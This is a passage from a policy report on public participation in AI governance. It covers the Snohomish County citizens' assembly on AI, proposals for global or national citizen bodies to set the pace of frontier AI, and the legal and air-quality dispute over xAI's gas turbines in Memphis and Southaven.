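The survey included some ways of deciding how much risk is acceptable. The experts mildly supported asking a range of experts what level they would accept (0.63), borrowing limits from industries such as aviation (0.61), and weighing costs against benefits (0.59). They were neutral about inferring a limit from the risks people already take, for example when they drive (−0.02). Their caution about the last idea was justified, because bystanders do not choose to live with someone else's AI system in the way that drivers choose to drive. None of these methods involved asking members of the public directly what level of risk they would accept.

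The OECD's consultation reached the "consult" level of the IAP2 spectrum. Schuett and colleagues reported the answers in detail, which the NTIA did not do, but no decision depended on the answers because the OECD had no threshold of its own to set. The OECD continued the discussion at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 with the UK's AI Security Institute and a group that the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes as "leading experts".

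## Citizens' assemblies on AI, local and global

Official consultations mostly gather the views of people who volunteer them. Organisers of a citizens' assembly instead choose people by lottery, teach them about a subject and ask them to agree on recommendations. Assemblies have considered AI in Britain, Belgium and the United States, and some campaigners now want a global one to help decide how fast the most capable systems should advance.

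### How residents of Snohomish County wrote AI rules

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has more than 870,000 people and is the largest place in the United States to have held such an assembly. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) explains that reporters had used public records to show that city officials in the region were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. In the summer of 2025 the county council voted 3–1 to hold an assembly on the county's own use of AI, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). The non-profit National Civic League ran it through a programme called Civic Genius.

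The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* describes a two-stage lottery. Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to random addresses, and staff delivered about 250 invitations by hand to social services and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. Civic Genius then used software to draw 40 people from those who replied, matching the group to the county on traits such as age, gender, race and geography. The draw couldn't correct for interest in AI, and people who found the subject boring probably didn't reply.

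Thirty-two of the 40 came on the first day and 29 stayed to vote, according to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. Each received $500 for about 40 hours, or roughly $12.50 an hour, which is below the state's minimum wage. The organisers also provided childcare.

The members met for three weekends in May and June 2026. On the first, they questioned specialists in technology, law and government and went through a list of AI tools the county already used, including Cora, which helps 911 operators decide what to ask callers. On the second, they acted out scenes, such as someone reporting a heart attack to an AI phone operator that was slow to understand, and then wrote proposals and commented on each other's. On the third, they edited the proposals and voted anonymously.

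A proposal needed 80 per cent support to pass. If all 29 members voted, that meant 24 votes, so any six members could block it. The assembly passed 35 of more than 50 proposals. One failed proposal was that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or class of job. It received 23 of 29 votes (79 per cent), one short of passing.

The members asked the county to tell residents immediately when they are dealing with an AI system. They wanted an employee to check any automated result that harms a resident, and they wanted the resident to be able to appeal. They also proposed an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. The board would sort the county's AI systems by risk and plan how to audit them.

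The council had promised only to receive the recommendations formally. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council recognised the assembly's work in July and that councillors said they would consider making the recommendations law. In *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (Sanford, 2026), Councillor Jared Mead, one of the assembly's sponsors, expected that the council could not adopt everything but said he would be disappointed if it filed the proposals away. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, which advertises a November discussion of the assembly, gives the number of proposals members approved but mentions no resulting law. A few months is a short time for a county to legislate, so the lack of any mention doesn't amount to a rejection.

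### Who sets the question and picks the speakers

The members wrote the recommendations, but other people had already made choices that limited what they could recommend.

The first choice in setting up Snohomish County's assembly on AI was what question to ask. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* announced that members would consider how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". This wording assumes that the county will use AI and that AI can improve its services. Hillary Moralez, who described herself as a bit of a Luddite, arrived hoping to stop everything and came to see that this was "completely not an option". The other members may have persuaded her, or she may have noticed that the question didn't offer stopping as an option.

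The question also excluded most discussion of data centres. Jessica Rhodes, who works at a primary school, complained that facilitators were dismissive whenever someone raised the environment. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, said the group had to concentrate on what the county controls directly. Cambridge's city manager had a similar reason for limiting his review board in 1976. But American counties often have some say over where large buildings go, so leaving out data centres was a choice as well as a practical necessity.

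The organisers also chose the speakers, who included university researchers, a city councillor who works for Dell Technologies, the head of a procurement company called Civic Marketplace, and a former prime minister of Norway who was in town. None of the speakers worked for the county, so members could question people from the technology industry but not the officials who would have to follow the assembly's rules. The county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although another councillor, Nate Nehring, had suggested sending people from the IT department. The executive's worry was reasonable, but staff could have answered questions for an hour and then left.

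Whoever prepares the briefing has less visible power. A briefing that gives a 911 tool's average accuracy will prompt a different discussion from one that describes the calls it got wrong. Members can partly make up for this by asking their own questions. Al Hleileh, the head of Civic Marketplace, recalled members asking whether a system could be wrong in a particular case as well as on average, and what would happen to their data if another company bought the supplier. He said he rarely heard such questions from people who work in government technology. His praise is weaker evidence because his company sponsored the article in which it appeared.

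How an assembly's proposals are drafted also matters. In Snohomish the members edited their own text on screens, but the county's lawyers would still have to turn "the tool is the best solution" into something enforceable. Paris's permanent citizens' assembly, which the democracy campaigner Claudia Chwalisz discusses in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, shares the drafting with the city. Joint drafting makes a proposal more likely to be legally workable, but it gives officials another chance to weaken it.

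### Who pays

Five foundations paid for the Snohomish assembly, covering the invitations, the members' stipends and the organisers' time. Nothing suggests that the foundations told anyone what to conclude, but their funding made it possible to ask this question rather than another. A foundation that cares about AI in government will pay for an assembly on that topic, while residents who want one on a proposed data centre may find no sponsor.

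Outside money also made the assembly easy for the county to ignore. A council that has spent its own budget on advice has to explain to voters why it ignored that advice. But a government that pays can choose the organiser, and may prefer one who will not embarrass it. A public fund that neither the council nor a company controls would reduce both problems.

An assembly's evaluators should also be separate from the people who helped design it. FIDE North America, which promotes deliberative democracy, advised on the design of the Snohomish assembly and was due to evaluate it, so it would be judging its own advice.

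### Earlier panels in Britain, Belgium and the United States

Three panels had recruited people by lottery to discuss AI before Snohomish did, although the National Civic League called Snohomish the first place to address AI policy with this kind of assembly. It may be the first American county to do so.

| | Members | Organiser | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, UK, 2023 | 11 | Connected by Data, a campaign group | Events held alongside the government's AI Safety Summit |
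| US assembly on high-risk AI, 2023 | 40 | Baobao Zhang's team at Syracuse University, with a non-profit | Uses of AI that could seriously harm people |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 | Belgian government | AI in the European Union |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 40 chosen, 29 voting | Civic Genius, for the county council | The county's own use of AI |

The British panel, with eleven members, was the smallest and dealt most directly with frontier AI. Its members attended talks at public fringe events while ministers and company heads met at the Bletchley Park summit. They could comment on the summit but not take part in it, and they called for citizens to have a place in decisions about AI. The panel was also too small to represent the country, since each member made up 9 per cent of the group.

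Zhang's assembly met online, so it could include people from across the United States. Its subject was national, but no government had asked for its advice. A government had asked for the Belgian panel's advice, and Belgium was chairing meetings of EU ministers at the time. But negotiators had agreed the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel began. The Snohomish assembly had the narrowest subject of the four, and a council could turn each of its recommendations into a rule.

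### Whether members learn, and whether governments listen

Members of the Snohomish assembly said they had learned from each other. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who expected to help the county get the most out of AI, said he had begun to consider its social effects. Moralez came to see how AI translation could help people use public services. Mead thought the members probably knew more about AI than any councillor who would vote on their proposals.

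These accounts are encouraging but weak evidence, because people who have given three weekends to an assembly rarely say they learned nothing. Researchers get better evidence by surveying members before and after and comparing them with similar people who did not take part. Stanford researchers did this in 2019 with about 500 American voters, who discussed national policy for a long weekend. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Views in the comparison group changed much less. The result shows that people can change their minds even on questions that divide the parties, but not that their new views were better.

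A debate in Snohomish about error rates is more useful for judging the members' competence. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15 per cent of the time, and others wanted a limit nearer 5 per cent. The members understood what was at stake, but a single limit is a poor rule because a mistake in a 911 call can kill someone, unlike a clumsy sentence in a newsletter. More than 95 per cent of them later supported auditing each system as often as its risk required, which deals with this problem. Someone who knew how engineers set safety limits might have reached that answer sooner.

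The best-known figures on how often governments adopt recommendations from deliberative processes come from a 2020 OECD review. It covered nearly 300 processes but had implementation data for only 55. In about three-quarters of those, governments carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in six they carried out none. Governments probably keep better records of advice they followed, so the true rate may be lower. The figures also count major and minor recommendations equally.

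Even when a government proposes something similar to what an assembly recommended, it can be hard to tell whether the assembly influenced it. Canada's citizens' assemblies on democratic expression recommended a digital regulator and an ombudsperson's office. A government bill in 2024 would have created bodies much like these, but many experts had asked for them too, and the bill lapsed the next year. Influence is easier to identify where officials must answer each recommendation in public. If a council adopts 20 proposals and explains why it rejected 15, residents can dispute its reasons.

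### Forty scientists at the UN

The UN chose the 40 members of its Scientific Panel on AI for their expertise. They are researchers from different disciplines and regions, and the panel released its first assessment on 1 July 2026. Governments met in Geneva the following week for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) explains that the panel gathers evidence and the dialogue turns it into direction for policymakers.

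Rebecca Finlay, who helped lead a session in Geneva, heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and other organisations. She argues that governments are making decisions without agreed measurements, as if they were regulating road safety without crash tests. Shared evidence would help, especially for countries that have no AI laboratories and would otherwise rely on other people's claims. She proposes scientific consensus, stronger testing institutes and open science. These bring in experts from more countries but give no one else a part in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

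The Citizens' Track on AI campaign aims to put "community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the heart of international AI governance". The community assemblies would be local discussions, and the global deliberation would bring together people from many countries. About 30 organisations support the campaign, including the Ada Lovelace Institute. Connected by Data, which ran a British panel on AI, is acting as its secretariat.

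The campaign published a white paper and held events in Geneva in July. At the end of the month it sent out recommendations for how the next dialogue could include citizens, so it was still asking for a formal place. In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The people most likely to attend such workshops already work on participation, and they will influence how everyone else takes part.

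If the campaign succeeds, it will produce more recommendations than any diplomat will read. If 500 communities each send ten to a three-day meeting of governments, someone will have to summarise 5,000 proposals, and that person could easily leave out a complaint that only a few places made. The communities would need a way to check the summary before governments saw it.

### A global assembly on the pace of frontier AI

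Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that a global citizens' assembly could help to slow the development of dangerous AI systems. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore, Sorota and Tang had already proposed sortition, the random selection of citizens, for AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023).

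Landemore and Tang published the essay in September 2026, soon after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had said that the frontier needed pacing and had pledged to admit outside evaluators. They think agreement among executives is not enough, because the race between companies is part of a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China to resist binding rules on the race between companies, saying that if they slow down, China wins.

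Many people describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Landemore and Tang instead compare it to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will take the hare.

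Here the stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. Some invented scores, each showing what one company gets, illustrate the game.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 7 | 3 |

The company should slow down if it is sure its rival will, because 10 is better than 7, and race if it is sure its rival will race, because 3 is better than 0. If it is unsure, let *p* be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing down is then worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better when *p* is more than one half. The company will therefore slow down without being forced to if it has enough reason to trust its rival, which Landemore and Tang call assurance.

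The argument depends on the payoff of 7 for gaining a lead. Landemore and Tang think that a lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because racing might ruin everyone, including the leader. An executive who thinks disaster unlikely, or a general who expects the leading country to dominate the others, might replace the 7 with a 12. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma after all, which trust alone would not solve.

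Even then, good monitoring could help. If a rival can see within days that a company has started racing, the rival can start racing too, and the company's lead will be brief. A brief lead might be worth 7, compared with 12 for a long one. So whichever game the companies are playing, Landemore and Tang have a good case for monitoring, provided it detects cheating quickly.

### Could an assembly be the witness?

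Landemore and Tang think assurance requires a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness that all sides believe. Outside evaluators could do the verifying, but those whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would work by arrangement with the companies and judge them against limits the companies had set. Landemore and Tang doubt that this would reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

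An assembly would be well suited to one part of the witness's job, saying what counts as going too fast, because people chosen by lottery have no shares in an AI company and no ministry to protect. Chwalisz told Stefanotti in *Citizens Assemblies* that assembly members also have less reason to please lobbyists, since they cannot stand for re-election and so need no campaign money.

It is less clear that an assembly could tell rivals whether one of them had cheated. Its members could not inspect a training run themselves, so they would depend on evaluators' reports. If Chinese officials suspected that an American evaluator was hiding something, 100 citizens who had listened to the same evaluator would hardly change their minds. Rivals may trust their own experts more than they trust an impartial public. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their medium-range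 missiles, each sent its own inspectors to the other's sites.

Selecting members would also be difficult. An assembly of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. That is fair to the people who would live with the risk, but American officials would probably object. The organisers could hardly run an honest lottery in China without the government's permission, and Chinese members would go home to a state that could punish them for their votes. Anonymous voting, which Snohomish used, would protect them only in part, because it could not conceal what they had said in discussion.

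The assembly would therefore work better as part of a system than as the sole witness. It could set the limit in public, and technical teams that each side trusted could check whether anyone had crossed it. A government that broke the limit would have to explain itself to people from many countries, including its own. Some governments would not care, but companies that sell to the public might.

### Kevin Frazier's council of 100

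Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, has proposed a smaller body with more direct power. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Tech Policy Press), he describes a council of 100 people who would represent the United States and serve for two years. They would spend the first three months learning how AI works and how developers train models on written constitutions, then select three constitutions. The government would use their selection to help decide which models to buy.

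This would give the public's choice commercial consequences, which it lacked in Anthropic's experiment with public voting. A company could still sell other models to everyone else, so the plan would not need a law binding the whole industry. The government would also not choose a single set of values for the country, since three constitutions would qualify.

However, the council would select constitutions rather than write them, and frontier AI companies would be among those supplying the candidates. If every candidate let a model collect the same personal data, for example, the council could not choose one that forbade it. Members could guard against this if they had the power to reject the whole list or send a draft back with changes. Experts from government and industry would also compile the training materials, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works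 with companies on testing models, would help to vet.

A two-year term gives members time to become competent, but it also gives companies time to lobby them. Lobbyists would have much more opportunity to influence 100 named people who decide which products federal agencies may buy than the little they have with 29 people who meet for three weekends and then disperse. The council would need rules on gifts, outside meetings and later jobs, like those for judges and regulators.

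None of Frazier's constitutions would settle how fast companies should build more powerful models. His council would have more power than Landemore and Tang's assembly, but over a narrower matter.

### Speed, secrecy and authority

Snohomish took about a year to get from the council's vote to a finished report, although the members needed only three weekends. Frontier companies can release several models in that time. Landemore acknowledges this problem in Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She says that with a few years to spare, the right course would be to deliberate in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly, but that "we may not have that much time".

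A faster option is to use AI itself. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* points out that companies could ask hundreds of millions of people the same question in a week, and suggests that their leaders may be best placed to run a global deliberation. The companies have the means, but they would be asking about limits on their own products, and an assembly that depended on them would lack the independence that Landemore and Tang want. People who answer a chatbot alone also don't talk to each other, which is what changed minds in Snohomish. Some developers would go further and use AI models in place of citizens. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise this in the Canadian centre's essays, because simulating a person's opinion does not let that person participate.

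Assemblies are better suited to questions that can wait. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that an assembly set limits before an emergency, so that officials can act quickly within them. Another assembly could later review whether the institutions had acted legitimately. Nobody would convene 100 people to decide whether to shut down a model while it was attacking a hospital, but an assembly could decide months earlier who may order a shutdown and what that person must disclose.

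Secrecy is harder to deal with, because some test results could help an attacker and a company's training plans could help a competitor. Ordinary people can keep secrets, as they do on American grand juries, where they are sworn to secrecy and hear evidence in private. The same arrangement could work for a national panel on AI. It would be much harder for a global one, because neither the American nor the Chinese government would show its most sensitive results to the other country's citizens. A global assembly would have to work from summaries, so the people who wrote them would have great power over its conclusions.

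Most assemblies only advise, and critics ask why 29 or 100 unelected people should do more. This is a good objection to letting an assembly make law, but a weaker one to requiring a reply to its recommendations, because elected officials would still make the decision and would only have to give reasons for it. Voters in Snohomish can remove their council if its reasons are bad. No equivalent body exists at the global level to promise a reply, and Landemore and Tang's assembly would need governments or companies to commit to its limit before they knew what the limit was.

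## Data centres and their neighbours: xAI in Memphis

People who live near a data centre may be able to speak at a permit hearing, appeal to a local board or go to court. Residents of south-west Memphis, Tennessee, and their allies have done all three in a dispute with xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the Grok chatbot. (SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and some reports now call it SpaceXAI.)

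### Why Memphis wanted the data centre

The Greater Memphis Chamber of Commerce announced in June 2024 that xAI would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in the city. Local officials had already negotiated privately with the company for months, according to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm that represents xAI's opponents. xAI had signed confidentiality agreements with the city's utility and others. Chow (2025) reports in *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* that city councillor Yolanda Cooper-Sutton learned of the project from the news.

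Memphis had good reasons to want xAI. The data centre, later named Colossus 1, took over a factory that Electrolux had opened with $188 million in subsidies and then closed. Shelby County, which includes Memphis, was losing people faster than anywhere else in the country, and Tennessee governments depend heavily on property tax because the state does not tax income. xAI did not ask for a property tax reduction and was forecast to pay Memphis at least $25 million a year. The company expected total tax revenue to exceed $100 million by 2026, according to Fortune (2025).

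Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that began as a community of freed slaves, is a few miles from the site. Industry had polluted the area for decades. A sterilising plant in South Memphis released ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer, until it closed in 2024. The American Lung Association had also given the county an F for ozone, the main ingredient of smog. People with lung disease are at greater risk from further pollution, so an increase that looks small to a regulator may do more harm in Boxtown than elsewhere.

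### Turbines that needed no permit

In August 2024 the utility could offer xAI 50 megawatts of electricity, about a third of what the company wanted. xAI brought in gas turbines, eventually 35 of them, with a combined capacity of 421 megawatts. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles. One of these gases, nitrogen dioxide, also irritates the lungs. Manufacturers' data suggested that the 35 turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

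Under the federal Clean Air Act, a large new source of pollution normally needs a permit before it is built. Regulators review the emissions, invite public comment and require pollution controls. E&E News' *How come I can’t breathe?* reports that xAI's consultant, Shannon Lynn, said the company's turbines needed no federal permit because they were temporary. The county health department accepted this argument. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines it meant to keep, but Lynn said the company would not install pollution controls until the county approved the application.

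Residents noticed the turbines first. When Mayor Paul Young said only 15 of the 35 were running, the law centre arranged a flight with a thermal camera and found heat coming from 33. Hundreds of people attended the county's hearing that April, and the county received 1,700 comments on the permit. On 2 July it approved the 15 turbines. By then the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, had threatened to sue, and xAI removed the other 20. The Chamber described the permitted turbines as emergency backup, according to WREG. xAI promised its emissions controls would make the site "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country".

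The law centre appealed on behalf of the NAACP and a local group. The county's air pollution board heard arguments for seven hours in December 2025 and dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer have any practical effect (Action News 5's *Shelby Co. Air Pollution Control Board denies appeal over xAI’s turbine use* (2025)). The vote was 6–1, according to the Memphis Flyer. The unpermitted turbines had been removed months earlier. If an appeal takes that long to reach a hearing, a company can run temporary turbines for a year and remove them before anyone rules on whether they were legal.

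### Across the state line

On the day of the appeal, an xAI affiliate bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the company's second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway* (2025) attributes the choice to resistance that had slowed approvals in Tennessee. Mississippi's environmental regulators accepted that turbines on trailers were "mobile" and "temporary", so they needed no permit or hearing. The law centre says the public did not learn that the turbines were running until November, when neighbours complained about the noise.

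xAI acknowledged 27 unpermitted turbines in January 2026. By July there were 59, according to Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*, which obtained the regulators' emails through a records request. The number later reached 69.

The EPA had meanwhile restated its position that such turbines need permits, a policy that Floodlight's *A different set of rules* describes as decades old. In the same month, xAI applied to build a permanent plant with 41 turbines at Southaven. According to the law centre, nobody spoke in favour of the plant at the state's only public hearing, in February. On 5 March the regulators emailed notice that the decision meeting would be held on 10 March, an election day, in Jackson, about 200 miles from Southaven. The NAACP (2026) protested about the date, but the permit board approved the plant.

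In April the NAACP sued xAI for running the temporary turbines without permits. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that regulation of this kind could threaten national security and that Mississippi had already decided no permit was needed (IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*). Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October, holding that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the Act (Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026).

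On 30 October she also refused xAI's own request for dismissal and ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's clean-air plan. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports that she had not yet decided whether to order a shutdown while the case continued. The ruling was not a final judgment, but it was a serious setback for xAI because the exemption for mobile turbines was its main defence.

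Under an order agreed with the state, xAI must remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027. In November Mississippi upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines, and by 1 December the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power supplier, had connected Colossus 2 to its grid, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026). Musk says the connection will supply almost a gigawatt, which the authority has not confirmed. He has also announced two more data centres in Southaven (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*), so electricity demand there will probably keep growing.

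### Four measurements of the air in Memphis

South Memphis had gone more than a decade without a government air monitor. Four groups tried to provide the missing measurements, but they chose different pollutants, places and periods.

| Who measured | What | Where and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's contractor | Nitrogen dioxide, formaldehyde and others, but not ozone | Three sites, two days in June 2025 | "No dangerous levels" |
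| University of Memphis | Mainly fine particles | Computer model of two neighbourhoods, checked against satellite and ground data | Fine particles up about 1% |
| University of Tennessee | Nitrogen dioxide | Satellite data from before and after June 2024 | Average up 3%; peaks up 79% around the site and 9% in Boxtown |
| Residents' groups | Fine particles and ozone | Sensors at three sites, November 2025 to March 2026 | Fine particles above 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 62% of hours |

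The city called its results "definitive and reassuring". But Krystal Pollitt, a Yale epidemiologist, told the local newsroom MLK50 (2025) that the wind had been blowing the wrong way to carry the turbines' emissions to the Boxtown monitor, which stood under a church's stairs. The contractor recorded a west wind by the first evening, though, and Boxtown is east of the turbines, so some exhaust may have reached the church late that day.

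The test also could not have detected a short peak. Each sample collected air for roughly 12 hours, and the laboratory could detect nitrogen dioxide only above about 20 parts per billion. If the level had been 100 parts per billion, the federal one-hour limit, for one hour and zero for the other 11, the average would have been about 8, too low for the laboratory to detect.

The University of Memphis team explains its work in The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*. The researchers put the company's own emissions figures into an EPA-approved model to calculate how the pollution would spread. The modelled result holds only if those figures were right, as the Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality* noted. The researchers also compared satellite readings of fine particles before and after the turbines started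 and found no significant change. They cited the city's two-day test as confirmation, although that test had the weaknesses Pollitt described.

Chow's magazine, TIME, asked researchers at the University of Tennessee for the analysis. They warned that a nearby power plant had also been running more, so xAI may not have caused the whole increase. And satellites measure nitrogen dioxide through a column of air, not just in the air people breathe at ground level.

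These three results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Average pollution could have changed very little while short peaks near the turbines became much worse. A 1 per cent rise in fine particles can also matter where levels are already above the national limit. The city and the company treated average pollution as an answer to complaints about particular days.

The residents' groups used small sensors, which they first tested for a month beside official monitors. *Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed* (Stephenson, 2026) reports that fine particles averaged more than 15 micrograms per cubic metre in one area, against an annual federal standard of 9. The county health department replied that the sensors did not meet EPA rules and that a short period should not be compared with an annual standard. Officials in Norco had objected on similar grounds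 to the bucket samples, although those covered only a few minutes and the Memphis sensors ran for four months.

The department was right that four winter months of readings can't prove a breach of a standard that regulators calculate from three years of data. But it had no monitor of its own in the area, and reopened plans for one only after the dispute began. The sensor readings are good evidence that the air was bad, but they do little to identify who polluted it. The groups plan a further report that will use wind direction to trace the sources.

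### What satellites detected at Southaven

The evidence against the Southaven turbines is much stronger. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared satellite readings from April to July 2026 with the same days and hours in the previous two years. Nitrogen dioxide within five kilometres of the turbines had risen by about half relative to the surrounding area. Among 656 urban locations in the United States, they found no other increase since 2020 that was as unusual. The increase extended downwind and grew as xAI added turbines, and nearby power plants could not account for it.

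About 116,000 people, 76 per cent of them Black, live in the affected area. Roughly two-thirds live in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorised the turbines. The nearest recently active official monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 kilometres away.

Scientists disagree about how much the turbines emit. Qiang and colleagues estimated 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour by adding up what each turbine should produce, given its model and how much it ran. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) estimates 870 kilograms an hour from satellite images of the plume.

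Gauld and colleagues had tested their method on seven power plants with meters in their chimneys and found that its readings were too low, so they multiplied their results by 1.78. This correction explains only part of the gap, because their figure without it is about 490 kilograms an hour, still more than double the other estimate. The lower estimate could be wrong if the turbines emit more than their specifications suggest, and the higher one if a correction based on remote power plants does not suit a city. Records of gas deliveries imply between 181 and 309 kilograms an hour, which supports the lower estimate. Continuous meters on the temporary turbines would settle the question, but the state does not require them.

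The two estimates are about five and 19 times what the permanent plant may emit. This is mainly because only 14 of the 69 temporary turbines have selective catalytic reduction, which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from exhaust.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the pollution causes about 4.4 early deaths a year. If the higher emissions figure is right and deaths rise in proportion, the number would be nearer 18. Neither figure includes the effects of ozone or the direct effects of nitrogen dioxide. Fine particles form as the gases drift, so only about half of the estimated deaths occur within 150 kilometres. Many of the people at risk therefore live too far away to have heard of the hearings.

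xAI said in July that its data showed that local air "continues to meet or exceed EPA standards" (Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year* (2026)). That may be true, since pollution can rise by half without breaching a limit, but there is no official monitor in the area to confirm it. Qiang and colleagues also report a finding that helps the company. Once they counted sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles as well, the turbines did about as much damage per unit of electricity as the regional grid, which still burns coal.

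Even so, calling the turbines "temporary" made pollution controls look like a waste of money. In one year, the equipment on a new turbine prevents health damage worth about 18 per cent of its cost. Over 30 years, it prevents damage worth about one and a half times its cost, but less than 30 per cent of its cost if Mississippi counts only damage to its own residents.

### Who paid for the evidence

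The NAACP's lawyers came from the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice, another non-profit law firm. Southwings, an aviation group, helped obtain the aerial and thermal images. Memphis Community Against Pollution and a research group called CEEJH ran the residents' air-monitoring project. The Memphis group said in 2025 that it would spend $250,000 on the work, and funders included the Sierra Club and the Rockefeller Foundation. Neither the city nor the county helped pay for the monitors on residents' homes.

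xAI hired lawyers and environmental consultants and had the Chamber of Commerce on its side. The Chamber used to depend mostly on government funding. It now relies on private money, and xAI quickly became its biggest investor. Chow found the company's name on the Chamber's main conference room. That doesn't make the Chamber's case about jobs and taxes wrong, but residents had reason to be wary of its assurances about the air.

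Boxtown's residents had more help than most neighbourhoods can expect. Musk's fame probably attracted some of it, and people living beside an unknown company's turbines might have found it harder to get aerial thermal images of them.

### Avoiding the hearing altogether

Officials in both states narrowed the residents' role in several ways also seen in Woburn and Norco. When Mississippi reviewed the permanent plant, it set aside comments about the temporary turbines on the same site because those turbines did not need a construction permit. Shelby County held its hearing when dozens of turbines were already running, and later ruled out comparing residents' measurements with federal standards. Anyone who wanted to object had to learn regulatory terms such as "mobile source". Christian Dennis, a young protester, said critics called people like him "anti-business extremists", which is a way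 of dismissing their motives without answering their evidence.

But officials gained most from classifying the turbines as temporary, which removed the need for a permit and a hearing. This method did not feature in those earlier disputes. Such an exemption is sensible for a generator that keeps a hospital running after a storm, but much harder to defend for a power station that has more capacity than most nuclear reactors and whose turbines will have been on one site for nearly two years.

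The state let xAI move quickly by taking away residents' chance to object before the pollution began. xAI would say that it could not wait. Speed matters to a company competing to train the most capable model, and connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, as can a full permit review.

### What residents could influence

The campaign had some effect at Colossus 1, where the number of turbines fell from 35 to 15 and the permit required pollution controls. In August 2025 the city council set aside a quarter of the city's tax revenue from xAI for the neighbourhoods nearest the company's sites. Water activists had feared that xAI would draw on the city's drinking-water aquifer, and Musk began building an $80 million plant to recycle sewage water for cooling. Sarah Houston, who directs the non-profit Protect Our Aquifer, welcomed the plant but asked who would run it if xAI left.

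It is hard to tell how much of this the residents caused, since xAI might have built the water plant anyway, given its needs. Their success over the turbines was also incomplete, because pressure in Tennessee seems to have helped push the next set into Mississippi, and much of the pollution from there blew back into Memphis.

Residents could argue about the project's exhaust but not its purpose, and no hearing covered the models trained at the site. ProPublica reported that some people in Memphis were upset by antisemitic and racist posts from Grok, but a health department that issues air permits has no power over what a chatbot writes. This limit is reasonable, because people who live near the computers have no better claim than anyone else to decide how Grok behaves.

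Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that the federal government cited the data centre's purpose as a reason to stop the lawsuit, telling the court that the US military used a version of Grok for targeting and intelligence. Judge Brown did not consider national security relevant to whether the turbines needed permits. Her ruling allowed the residents' case to continue, but it also confirmed that the case was only about air pollution.

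### Opposition elsewhere and the 2026 elections

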